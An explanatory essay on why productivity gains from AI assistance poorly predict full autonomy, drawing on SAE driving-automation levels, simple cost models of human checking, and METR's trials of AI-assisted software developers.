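# Why productivity gains from AI assistance poorly predict full autonomy

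## Assistance, supervision and full autonomy

Productivity gains from AI assistance are the time people save, or the quality they add, by working with an AI tool. Forecasters and managers often use these gains to predict how soon AI will do the same work alone, but how well the gains predict this depends on what the person was doing while the AI worked. Engineers who build driving systems have had shared terms for describing the person's role since 2014, and many of these terms also apply to other jobs, including programming.

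### A coding task and a commute

An *assisted task* is one in which an AI does part of the work and a person directs, checks or corrects it. For example, a developer at an online shop might need to let customers change the email address on their account. The developer describes the change to a coding agent, a program built on a language model that can read files, edit them and run tests, and the agent writes the code in a few minutes. The developer reads the code and sees that the shop would switch to the new address without notifying the old one, so a thief with a stolen password could take over an account without the owner knowing. The developer asks for a fix, reads the code again and releases it.

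In the driving counterpart, a commuter is on a motorway in a car that holds its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. Past a bend, a roadworker is waving traffic onto the hard shoulder. The car carries on in its lane, so the commuter takes the wheel and follows the worker's signal.

An *intervention* is any moment when a person corrects the AI, redirects it or takes over from it. Taking the wheel and asking for the missing notice are both interventions. So are minor steps, such as rewording an instruction after the agent has edited the wrong file.

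*Uplift* is how much faster or better people work with an AI tool than without it. If the email change takes four hours by hand and two hours with the agent, including reading and fixing, the uplift is twofold. Uplift is harder to express as speed for the motorway commuter, who arrives at about the same time either way. It would have to be measured as less fatigue or fewer crashes.

*Unsupervised operation* means that the AI does the whole task and nobody checks the work before it takes effect. If the shop releases the agent's code unread, the operation is unsupervised even if a developer finds and fixes the flaw a week later, after customers complain. One careful reading before release can catch an error in code, but a steering command takes effect at once, so the only useful check is a person who watches the road the whole time. The *unassisted success rate* is the share of tasks an AI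 completes correctly with no intervention.

*Full autonomy* means unsupervised operation across the whole range of situations a job contains, at an acceptable rate of failure. A team might let an agent update the version numbers of its software libraries without review. The agent is then unsupervised, but only for a small part of a developer's job, which gives little idea of how it would handle the email change. The acceptable rate of failure also varies, since an occasional misaligned button matters much less to a shop than an occasional collision does to a carmaker.

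Engineers often count reliability in *nines*. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts failures tenfold. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, which puts 95% at about 1.3. The figure needs a unit and a definition of failure to be meaningful. Three nines per mile is one failure in a thousand miles. For a commuter who drives 30 miles a day, that is a failure about every 33 working days, which would be tolerable for hesitant lane changes but not for crashes. The same car has fewer than two nines per fifteen-mile trip, because each trip contains fifteen chances to fail.

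### The SAE driving levels

The usual scale for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving features by how they divide the driving between person and system. Driving here means steering, controlling speed and watching for hazards from moment to moment, not choosing the destination or route. Each level applies to a feature, not a whole car, so one car can operate at level 2 on the highway and level 4 when parking itself.

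| Level | Name (2021) | Steering and speed | Watching the road | When the system cannot cope | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Any |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person takes over on request | Limited |
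| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System brings the car to a safe state | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System brings the car to a safe state | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

"Limited" refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and places the manufacturer designed the feature for. To reach a safe state, the car might pull onto the shoulder, turn on its hazard lights and call roadside assistance.

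The most important distinction here is between level 2 and level 4. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, summarises level 2 for the public as "You Drive, You Monitor" and level 4 as "System Drives, You Ride". On a clear stretch of motorway, a passenger in the back seat might not be able to tell them apart, because in both cases the system steers, brakes and accelerates. But a level 2 feature has only a limited ability to detect and respond to events, so SAE International's definition includes a driver who must watch for whatever the feature cannot recognise, such as a worker waving traffic aside, and act on it immediately. The plain-language glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a rule of thumb for the lower levels: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." At level 4 nobody has to watch or intervene while the feature is engaged. The person in the driving seat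 is a passenger and may be asleep, and if the motorway ends and nobody takes over, the car must handle that too.

Level 3 falls awkwardly in between. The system watches the road, so the person may look away but must stay alert enough to take over when the system issues a request. Falling asleep is therefore unacceptable at level 3, though it is fine at level 4.

Older names such as "partial" and "high" automation are easy to read as amounts of a single quantity. SAE International's September 2026 edition replaces most of them with short descriptions that make the person's role explicit. The level 2 description now includes "continual driver supervision necessary", while level 4 is described as automated driving under defined conditions, with "human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

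The SAE roles are technical and don't determine legal responsibility, but legislators have drawn a similar boundary. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as a person in an authorised vehicle who is in a position to control it while an engaged self-driving feature drives. The Act shifts legal responsibility for the driving away from that person, although the section containing the definition was not yet in force when the Act received royal assent. In the United States, according to NHTSA, policymakers are still working on questions of liability and insurance. Whoever is responsible for failures has a reason to want higher reliability before letting the driver look away, and that reason is much weaker for a company whose customers must keep watching.

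The coding example has the same structure. Under SAE International's definitions, a level 2 driver must do whatever part of the driving the system doesn't, supervise the system and intervene, decide when to switch it on or off, and take over immediately when necessary. The shop's developer has the same duties with the coding agent, writing the parts it leaves out, reading its changes, choosing which jobs to give it and sometimes rewriting the code by hand. An agent nearer to level 4 would make changes, within a defined class, that go live without anyone reading them, and the previous version would be restored automatically if anything broke.

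### What a level leaves out

A driving automation level describes what a system is designed to do. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify it. A prototype designed for level 4 therefore counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel, ready to step in. As evidence, however, the miles it covers are assisted miles, because the driver was there to prevent a crash.

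Work can also be supervised on paper when nobody is checking it. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver under the SAE definitions, and a developer who approves the agent's code without opening it is still listed as the reviewer. A trial or a company log may therefore record a "human in the loop" whether or not anyone checked the work.

The levels also do not measure progress. SAE International rules out fractions, so a level 2 feature that needs a driver's help half as often as last year's version is still level 2. Drivers may much prefer it and engineers may have made real advances, but the driver and the system divide the work as before until the manufacturer designs a feature that can do without the driver. A higher level is not necessarily harder to build, either. Shuttles on enclosed tracks at airports have run at level 4 for decades, because physical barriers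 keep out nearly everything that makes driving hard. A level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

A developer of AI can reach unsupervised operation by making the system more reliable or by narrowing the conditions until the existing system is reliable enough. Waymo's driverless robotaxi service is level 4 because it is limited to particular cities. SAE International considers it a mistake to call a service confined to one city centre "full automation", since a person who cannot drive would still be unable to go everywhere that a driver can. Level 5 is measured against a typically skilled human driver, so even a level 5 car may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm.

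The SAE levels also set no performance requirement, such as a maximum failure rate, so a level 4 feature that crashed every week would still be level 4. Full autonomy, as defined above, therefore needs a separate reliability condition.

### From "twice as fast" to "alone"

The inference at issue is that, since people with AI are now twice as fast, AI will soon do the job alone. This is a forecast of full autonomy based on a measurement of uplift.

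Predicting full autonomy from uplift, the productivity gain from AI assistance, is appealing because both tend to rise as models improve. A better model leaves the developer with fewer mistakes to fix, which raises uplift, and it also finishes more tasks without help, which raises the unassisted success rate. Twofold uplift leaves the person with half the original hours of work and tenfold uplift leaves a tenth, so it seems natural to extend the series to zero. Uplift is also easier to observe. A firm can time its staff with and without the tool, but to find out how an AI performs alone across a whole job, it has to let the AI work alone, at least in a realistic test, and deal with whatever goes wrong.

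Uplift is measured with a person present to catch failures, but autonomy depends on what happens without that person. A developer who catches the missing security notice loses perhaps ten minutes, and a study of uplift would record only that delay. It would not show that some customers would have lost their accounts if no developer had been there.

Two hypothetical agents might each make a developer twice as fast. The first produces routine code very quickly but has never finished a whole change correctly without help. The second gets nineteen changes in twenty right, but nobody can tell which one is wrong without reading all twenty. A forecaster who saw only the twofold speedup could not tell which agent was at work, and would expect autonomy too early from the first and possibly too late from the second, which might need only an inexpensive automatic test to catch the bad change.

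Predictions of full autonomy based on productivity gains from AI assistance can be too early or too late, and both errors have happened. Driverless cars arrived later than forecast, even as driver assistance became common, while software agents improved faster than most forecasters expected. Productivity gains can still provide some information about autonomy, and much of the disagreement is over how much and under what circumstances.

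Several kinds of evidence bear on whether productivity gains from AI assistance predict full autonomy. Trials of assisted work compare the speed and quality of people who have an AI tool with those of people who do not. Driving records cover miles, crashes and takeovers, with and without a driver at the wheel, and can be compared with years of dated forecasts. Researchers use tests of agents working alone to estimate a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which they predict that an agent will succeed at a stated rate. Mathematical models of long tasks derive the chance of finishing from the chance of an error at each step. Logs of everyday use record how often people interrupt or correct agents. Other evidence concerns whether supervised use itself brings autonomy closer, for example by giving developers human corrections on which to train the next system.

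## What a productivity gain measures when a person checks the work

A small model of one assisted task, with illustrative numbers, shows how uplift depends on the unassisted success rate. The task takes a person 60 minutes by hand. With an AI tool, a draft arrives after 5 minutes and the person checks it in 10. A correct draft goes straight into use. If the draft is wrong, the person discards it and does the task by hand. With p for the unassisted success rate, the expected time per task in minutes is

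T = 15 + (1 − p) × 60

and the speed-up is 60 / T.

With p = 0.70, the average task takes 33 minutes, a 1.8-fold speed-up. With p = 0.95 it takes 18 minutes, a 3.3-fold speed-up, and with p = 0.999 it takes just over 15 minutes, a 4.0-fold speed-up. Between p = 0.95 and p = 0.999, failures fall from 50 per thousand tasks to one, but the average task gets less than three minutes shorter. Drafting and checking take 15 minutes however good the AI is, so even a perfect AI would give only a 4.0-fold speed-up. An AI that succeeds less than a quarter of the time makes the person slower.

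Uplift can also rise even if the AI doesn't improve. If a clearer display of the AI's changes halves the checking time to 5 minutes, the speed-up at p = 0.70 rises from 1.8 to 2.1. With the old display, the AI would need p = 0.78 for the same speed-up.

Someone who knew all the times involved could calculate the failure rate from the speed-up, since in this example 1 − p = 1/S − 1/4, where S is the speed-up. But when the speed-up is near its maximum of 4, a small change in it implies a large change in the failure rate. A speed-up of 3.80 implies a failure rate of about 1.3%, and one of 3.98 implies about 0.13%. A tenfold difference in failure rate therefore changes the speed-up by only about 5%, which would be hard to detect among people whose working times vary much more than that.

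*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, uses the same formula to estimate how much time each model could save an expert. The average task took 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes to review. Graders preferred the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 to the human expert's 39% of the time. GPT-5 drafted 90 times as fast as the expert, but the speed-up fell to 1.12 when the time spent reviewing its output and redoing unsatisfactory work was included. The older GPT-4o drafted 327 times as fast as the expert, but graders preferred its output only 12.5% of the time, so an expert using it would be slower than one working by hand. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that review time caps GPT-5's speed-up in this workflow at about 3.6. A later model, however good, would face nearly the same cap unless review also got faster.

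### When the checker can be dropped

Dropping the check saves 10 minutes per task, but failures then take effect. Let L be the extra loss, in minutes, from a failure that nobody catches, on top of the hour needed to redo the work. The person has to redo failed work in either case, so that hour cancels out of the comparison. Unsupervised operation is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < checking cost.

If an uncaught failure adds 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, the failure rate must be below 10/1,000, so p must exceed 99%. If it adds 100,000 minutes, most of a working year, p must exceed 99.99%.

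| Success rate | Minutes per task with the check | Speed-up with the check | Expected extra loss per unchecked task, L = 1,000 | Expected extra loss per unchecked task, L = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33 | 1.8 | 300 min | 30,000 min |
| 95% | 18 | 3.3 | 50 min | 5,000 min |
| 99% | 15.6 | 3.8 | 10 min | 1,000 min |
| 99.9% | 15.06 | 4.0 | 1 min | 100 min |
| 99.99% | 15.006 | 4.0 | 0.1 min | 10 min |

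The check takes 10 minutes per task, so it is worth keeping wherever the expected loss from unchecked errors is more than that. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time could therefore work alone in a job where each error loses 1,000 minutes, because the expected loss is only 1 minute per task. In a job where each error loses 100,000 minutes, dropping the check would lose an average of 100 minutes per task to save 10. The measured speed-up is fourfold in both jobs, so it can't be used to tell which one still needs the check.

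The speed-up increases sharply when the person stops checking the work. At 99.9% reliability and L = 1,000, the average time per task, including the occasional loss, falls from 15 minutes to about 6, nearly a tenfold gain over working by hand. Much of the gain from autonomy therefore appears only after the check is removed, which is the step a forecaster would want to use the gain to predict.

Faster checking raises uplift but makes unsupervised operation harder to justify. The display that cut the check to 5 minutes also lowers the failure rate below which dropping the check is worthwhile, from 1% to 0.5% when L is 1,000. An automatic test that needs no person makes unsupervised operation easier to justify, because it takes over the checker's job.

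The person in charge also has to know p, which requires checking tasks. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule to this decision. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a threshold, the person needs to check about 3 ÷ threshold tasks and find every one correct. That is roughly 300 tasks for the 1% threshold and 30,000 for 0.01%. At 10 minutes per check, those would take 50 hours and 5,000 hours.

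L is also hard to reduce to one number, because much of the loss may fall on someone other than the worker. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) adds penalties for unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation before comparing the costs of a human and an AI, and the worker may bear only a small part of these penalties. Suppose the firm loses 1,000 minutes to an uncaught failure but the developer loses only 100. At p = 0.95, the developer expects to lose 5 minutes by skipping a 10-minute check, so it makes sense for the developer to skip it, but the firm expects to lose 50 minutes. If the clock stops when the developer hands over the work, the recorded time is 5 minutes and the recorded speed-up is twelvefold.

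*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict formally. In its model, workers do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking, and a tiny change in ability can make them switch abruptly between these options. Workers can rationally check less than is good for the institution, even when the AI improves their basic rate of success. They can therefore stop checking before the AI is reliable enough to work unsupervised, and a time study would record the change as higher productivity.

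Making an AI more reliable costs money, and in the 60-minute example, going from 95% to 99.9% reliability saves a customer who keeps checking only about three minutes per task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated from experiments on computer-vision models that the cost of improving accuracy rises steeply as accuracy nears 100%. They conclude that partial automation is often the best choice for firms, even where full automation is feasible. This argument is weaker when an AI service serves many firms. In their calculations, spreading the development cost across firms raises the optimal levels of accuracy and automation.

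### Amdahl's law

A job also contains work that the AI does not touch. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for programs that run on many processors, gives the overall speed-up as

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that the tool affects and s is the speed-up on that share. However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) works an example from hardware design. If writing the design takes 20% of a project and AI makes it 20 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1.235, and instant writing would give only 1.25.

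Suppose tasks like the 60-minute one fill half of a developer's week. The developer's overall speed-up is then 1.3 at p = 0.70, 1.5 at p = 0.95 and 1.6 at p = 0.999. If the tasks fill three quarters of the week, the speed-up is 1.5 at p = 0.70. An overall speed-up of 1.5 can therefore come from an AI that fails 5% of the time on tasks that fill half the week, or 30% of the time on tasks that fill three quarters of it. A small gain is also weak evidence that autonomy is far off, because an AI that did half the job alone, perfectly and instantly, would only double the developer's output.

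*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the human work of specifying the task, dividing it up, checking the output and correcting errors. As long as any of these takes some time per decision, doubling the size of the task roughly doubles the human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but human effort still grows with the task unless all four take no time. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is built into the assumptions and could fail if agents learned during a task. The 60-minute example leaves out the time spent specifying the task. Adding 5 minutes to write instructions lowers the maximum speed-up from 4 to 3, and those 5 minutes would still be needed if no one checked the output.

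### Which tasks people delegate

People choose which tasks to hand to an AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. The agent gets 95% of the 60 routine tasks right, but only 20% of the other 40, which depend on unwritten knowledge of the business. Trying the agent on one of these harder tasks would take 63 minutes on average, so the developer delegates only the routine ones. The logs would cover only those delegated tasks, with a 95% success rate and a 3.3-fold speed-up. If the agent were given all 100 tasks, it would get 65% right.

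Selection can also make a better agent look worse. If a new version gets 60% of the harder tasks right, delegating them takes 39 minutes on average, which is faster than doing them without the agent, so the developer starts to delegate them. The success rate in the logs then falls from 95% to 81%, and the speed-up on delegated tasks falls from 3.3 to 2.3, even though the developer finishes the 100 tasks sooner.

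Anthropic (2026) found signs of selection in records of how people used its Claude models in November 2025. In chat conversations, Claude succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 19 hours, while in the evaluation group METR's tests on a fixed set of tasks, the figure was 2 hours. Anthropic's explanation is that users choose tasks they expect Claude to do successfully, and in conversation they can divide up the work and correct mistakes. The 19-hour figure reflects this human help, and it is also rough because Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

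The two explanations are hard to separate. Anthropic reports a success rate of 67% in chat conversations and 49% on requests sent through its programming interface, where it could see only single exchanges. The tasks also differed between the two. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), people who have used the AI longer have higher success rates, but they may have learned either to give better instructions or to judge better what to delegate. When an AI does a whole job unsupervised, nobody holds back the tasks that don't suit it.

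### Testing the assumptions

The 60-minute example assumes that the person catches every failure. If the person catches only 80% of them, the average time at p = 0.70 falls from 33 to 29 minutes, because the person redoes fewer tasks. The speed-up rises from 1.8 to 2.0, but 6% of tasks go out with an error. There is also less reason to keep a weaker check, since it prevents less harm, but that doesn't make the AI safe to use without one, so the comparison then has to include doing the task by hand.

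Checking also doesn't always take a fixed 10 minutes. Lijo models it as a search in which the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent looking. A worker who knows the AI's error rate checks less as the AI improves. If an existing error takes 5 minutes to find on average, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking, until checking stops being worthwhile. If people do adjust like this, uplift is more informative about reliability than the 60-minute example suggests. But a worker who overestimates the AI's reliability tenfold also saves about 12 minutes of checking, and loses more than 33 minutes in total once the missed errors are counted.

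Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust with an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs. When the reviewer's instructions gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through. The test used one AI model following stated costs, so it is limited evidence about people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious.

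People's effort and skill can also change with the tool. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show that making an AI more capable without making it more reliable can lower productivity, because people cut their own effort by more than the AI makes up for. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) identifies conditions under which better automatic checks leave people less able to catch errors if the automatic checker later stops working. A reviewer's record from last year may therefore overstate how many errors the same reviewer would catch now.

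Whether tasks fail independently matters most when deciding whether to drop the checker. At p = 0.99, a batch of 100 independent tasks contains one failure on average. If the agent has misread an instruction that applies to the whole batch, all 100 may fail together. The average failure rate can be the same in both cases, but 100 simultaneous failures may do far more harm than 100 separate ones, and a run of clean checks on similar tasks is weaker evidence of reliability than its length suggests. Assuming independence also makes retrying look better than it is. If the AI tries again after each failure and every attempt is independent, the expected time is 15/p, which gives a speed-up of 2.8 at p = 0.70, but an AI that lacks a necessary fact will keep failing.

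The 60-minute example also requires a check on every task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that lets AI carry out several steps in a row and checks only the final output. In one of the paper's examples, two steps take 14 units of time by hand. While the AI's success rate on the easier step is below about 92%, the firm uses AI for that step at most, and the total time falls only to about 10.4. Above that rate, the AI does both steps with a single check, and the total approaches 4 as the AI nears perfection. Most of the gain comes from the last 8 percentage points of reliability, whereas in the 60-minute example those points save almost no time. This result depends on the final check catching errors from every earlier step. Where it does, a sudden rise in uplift could be a sign that people have found they can check less often.

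Repairing a failed draft may also take much less time than redoing the task. If a wrong draft takes 10 minutes to fix, an AI with p = 0.70 brings the average task down to 18 minutes. An AI with p = 0.95 gives the same average if the person has to redo its failures from scratch, so two AIs can produce the same 3.3-fold speed-up even though one fails six times as often. For GPT-5 on GDPval, Lijo calculates that the speed-up could be between 1.12 and 3.56, depending on how much work a failed draft needs. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the drafts that lost to a human's, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", and the estimated speed-ups don't account for the consequences of such mistakes.

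Redoing the task cannot fix some failures. A commuter who has to watch the road throughout an hour's drive saves no time, no matter how reliable the car is. If an uncaught failure is as bad as losing 100,000 minutes, letting the car drive unsupervised becomes worthwhile once fewer than 0.06% of trips would end in one. The time saved stays at zero until the car reaches that threshold, however close it gets, and then rises to the full hour.

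## What trials of AI-assisted work have found

Most of the controlled evidence on productivity gains from AI assistance concerns programmers. The most useful series of trials comes from METR, which has also tested some of the same AI models working alone. In its first trial, AI made experienced developers slower, although they believed it had made them faster.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

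Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Because the developers defined the tasks before this assignment, access to AI could not affect how they defined them. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took two hours on average, including any corrections after another developer's review.

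Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts had forecast larger reductions, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with and without AI. But they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect. Screen recordings give a possible reason. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reading the AI's output or doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, and easier work may feel quicker, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed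 for ease. Whatever the reason, people surveyed about how much faster AI makes them can report a speedup when AI has slowed them down.

The trial provides little evidence about how the AI would perform unsupervised, because errors that the developers caught show up in the results only as extra time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, which is the closest figure to an unassisted success rate. It is a rough proxy, since a suggestion may cover only part of a task and most developers reported making major changes to the AI's code.

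The slowdown also depended on who was using the AI. In an earlier trial by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers with the assistant GitHub Copilot took 56% less time to write a basic web server than those without it. Becker and colleagues consider that task unrepresentative of most software work and probably similar to much of the AI's training data. Their own participants knew much about their projects that nobody had written down. Becker and colleagues also note that earlier studies, including some outside software, tend to find larger gains for less experienced workers. The same AI can therefore speed up a novice and slow down an expert on the same task, even though its chance of completing the task alone is the same.

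### The same tasks without a developer

METR (2025) had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 of the trial's tasks without a developer's help. The agent's code passed the project's own tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work. Even code that worked as intended usually lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules.

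With no successes in only 15 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 18%. These projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic agent that better tools might have improved.

METR estimated that fixing the agent's drafts would take 42 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed about 78 minutes to do the tasks from scratch. A developer starting from such a draft would save time only if prompting, waiting and finding the faults took less than the 36-minute difference. The margin may have been smaller, because METR's reviewers could compare the draft with the finished human version, which a developer would not have.

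METR had separately estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about one hour, and the 38% pass rate on somewhat longer tasks fits that estimate reasonably well. While AI was slowing these developers down, one of the models they were using could already, by itself, write working code for more than a third of a sample of their tasks. Becker and colleagues described this as "immense progress" over one to two years.

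A forecaster who looked only at the slowdown could easily have missed that progress, while the time horizon alone could have led to the conclusion that AI was ready to do half of such tasks unsupervised, even though none of the reviewed attempts was fit to merge. METR suggests that the results conflict partly because automatic tests check whether code works but don't cover much of what a project requires. The problem remained a year later. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of newer agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software fixes.

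### The follow-up trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explain why they distrust its results. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

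METR (2026) reports "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers. Becker and colleagues define this figure as the percentage change in completion time, so a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI. The last column below converts each change into a speed-up, where a value above 1 means that work was faster with AI.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
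|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these data alone do not show that AI helped. Becker and colleagues had attributed the original slowdown partly to large, mature projects, which suggests that the new developers should have gained more. The new developers' estimated gain was instead smaller, although the intervals are too wide to conclude much from this.

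METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. It bases this mainly on the developers and tasks missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

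A few such omissions can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 19. An eleventh task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the first ten, the trial would measure a 5% saving. Over all eleven, AI cuts the work from 40 hours to 21, a saving of 47.5%. METR's method gives long and short tasks roughly equal weight, so it would put the saving over all eleven at about 23%, still far more than 5%.

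Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the most laborious ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. But the developers' reluctance probably reflected lower pay as well as how useful AI had become, because METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to estimate how much selection could matter. It found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. TFD then estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half the relevant data was missing and resembled the high end of what METR had observed. TFD chose assumptions that favour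 a large speed-up, and offers the figure only as a rough indication of what selection could do. The figure may still be too low if many of the missing tasks were like the one that would have taken 20 hours by hand, because it is extrapolated from tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without AI.

The change between the two trials shows that low uplift isn't necessarily a lasting limit. Within about a year of the measured slowdown, some developers were turning down paid work to avoid programming without AI. This suggests that agents had become much more useful, but it doesn't show that anyone could safely stop checking the code. A developer who finishes a 20-hour job in two hours may spend much of that time correcting the agent.

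### When several agents work at once

By late 2025, some developers were starting an agent on one task and working on something unrelated until it finished. They told METR that they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The difficulty is partly that time spent can mean either elapsed time or the developer's attention. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and an agent also takes an hour but needs only 15 minutes of the developer's attention. The agent saves no elapsed time on that task, but it cuts the attention needed to a quarter, so a developer who keeps four such agents busy could finish four tasks an hour. A trial that assigns one task at a time would miss most of this gain. Measuring attention would capture it, but would not show whether the developer spent the 15 minutes reading correct code or fixing serious errors.

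Researchers who study records of ordinary work don't have to persuade anyone to give up AI. In a February 2026 note for METR, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of sessions that seven METR technical staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January. Deng had a language model read a compressed version of each transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. To estimate the time staff spent, Deng counted the ten-minute periods in which the person had typed at least one message, counting each period once even if several sessions were running.

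The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven people. The person with the largest saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng thinks running agents in parallel may substantially increase the savings, but seven people are too few to separate its effect from the effects of other differences between them.

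Deng treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift. In a check against 34 human estimates, the language model usually gave longer estimates than people did of how long tasks would take by hand. When several staff members estimated their own speed-ups over a few days, every answer was below the figure calculated from their transcripts. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, people's estimates were too high compared with measured times. The staff's answers were compared only with another estimate, so the result doesn't show that they had become better judges of their own speed.

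The method is also weak evidence about autonomy because it could count unnoticed errors as successes. The language model was told to treat a request as successful if the user moved on without complaint. The time record could also omit long stretches when the user read the agent's code without typing, and the agent could not work unsupervised until that reading became unnecessary. Deng considers transcripts useful for finding real failures and impressive individual successes, but warns that they leave out the tasks people never give to an AI.

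### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Agents also change which tasks people do. In Deng's check of the time estimates, one person's sample included eight completed pieces of work. About 47% of the estimated time to do that work by hand was for changes the person would not have made without AI. Some of the estimated time saved on such tasks is therefore not a real saving, because nobody would have spent that time.

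A developer might use an agent to build an internal dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. If the team thought the dashboard was worth only two hours of work, the speed-up is tenfold, but the value gained is only twice that of the hour spent. The developer may be no faster at the tasks they were already doing. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift*, published in May 2026, distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and shows that the three can differ greatly. The research group Epoch AI applies the same caution to its estimates of time saved by engineers working on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different, so the time needed to reproduce their output by hand overstates the gain.

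A METR survey of 349 technical workers, also from May 2026, asked about the value of their work separately from its speed. METR (2026) defined value as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The median worker reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the gain, and the 2025 trial is a good reason to doubt any such self-report. Even if the reports were accurate, we wouldn't know how much of the gain depended on the worker's judgement about what to build and when to reject the result.

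### A fixed task and two models

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) dealt with several of these problems by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each person to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

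This design means that participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, and METR doesn't need to recruit people willing to work without it. But the result compares two kinds of assisted work, so it measures the advantage of the newer model over the older one. It can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown of early 2025 without a separate estimate of how much Opus 4.6 improved on working by hand. It also comes from a single task, on which progress is unusually easy to measure because anyone can time the script.

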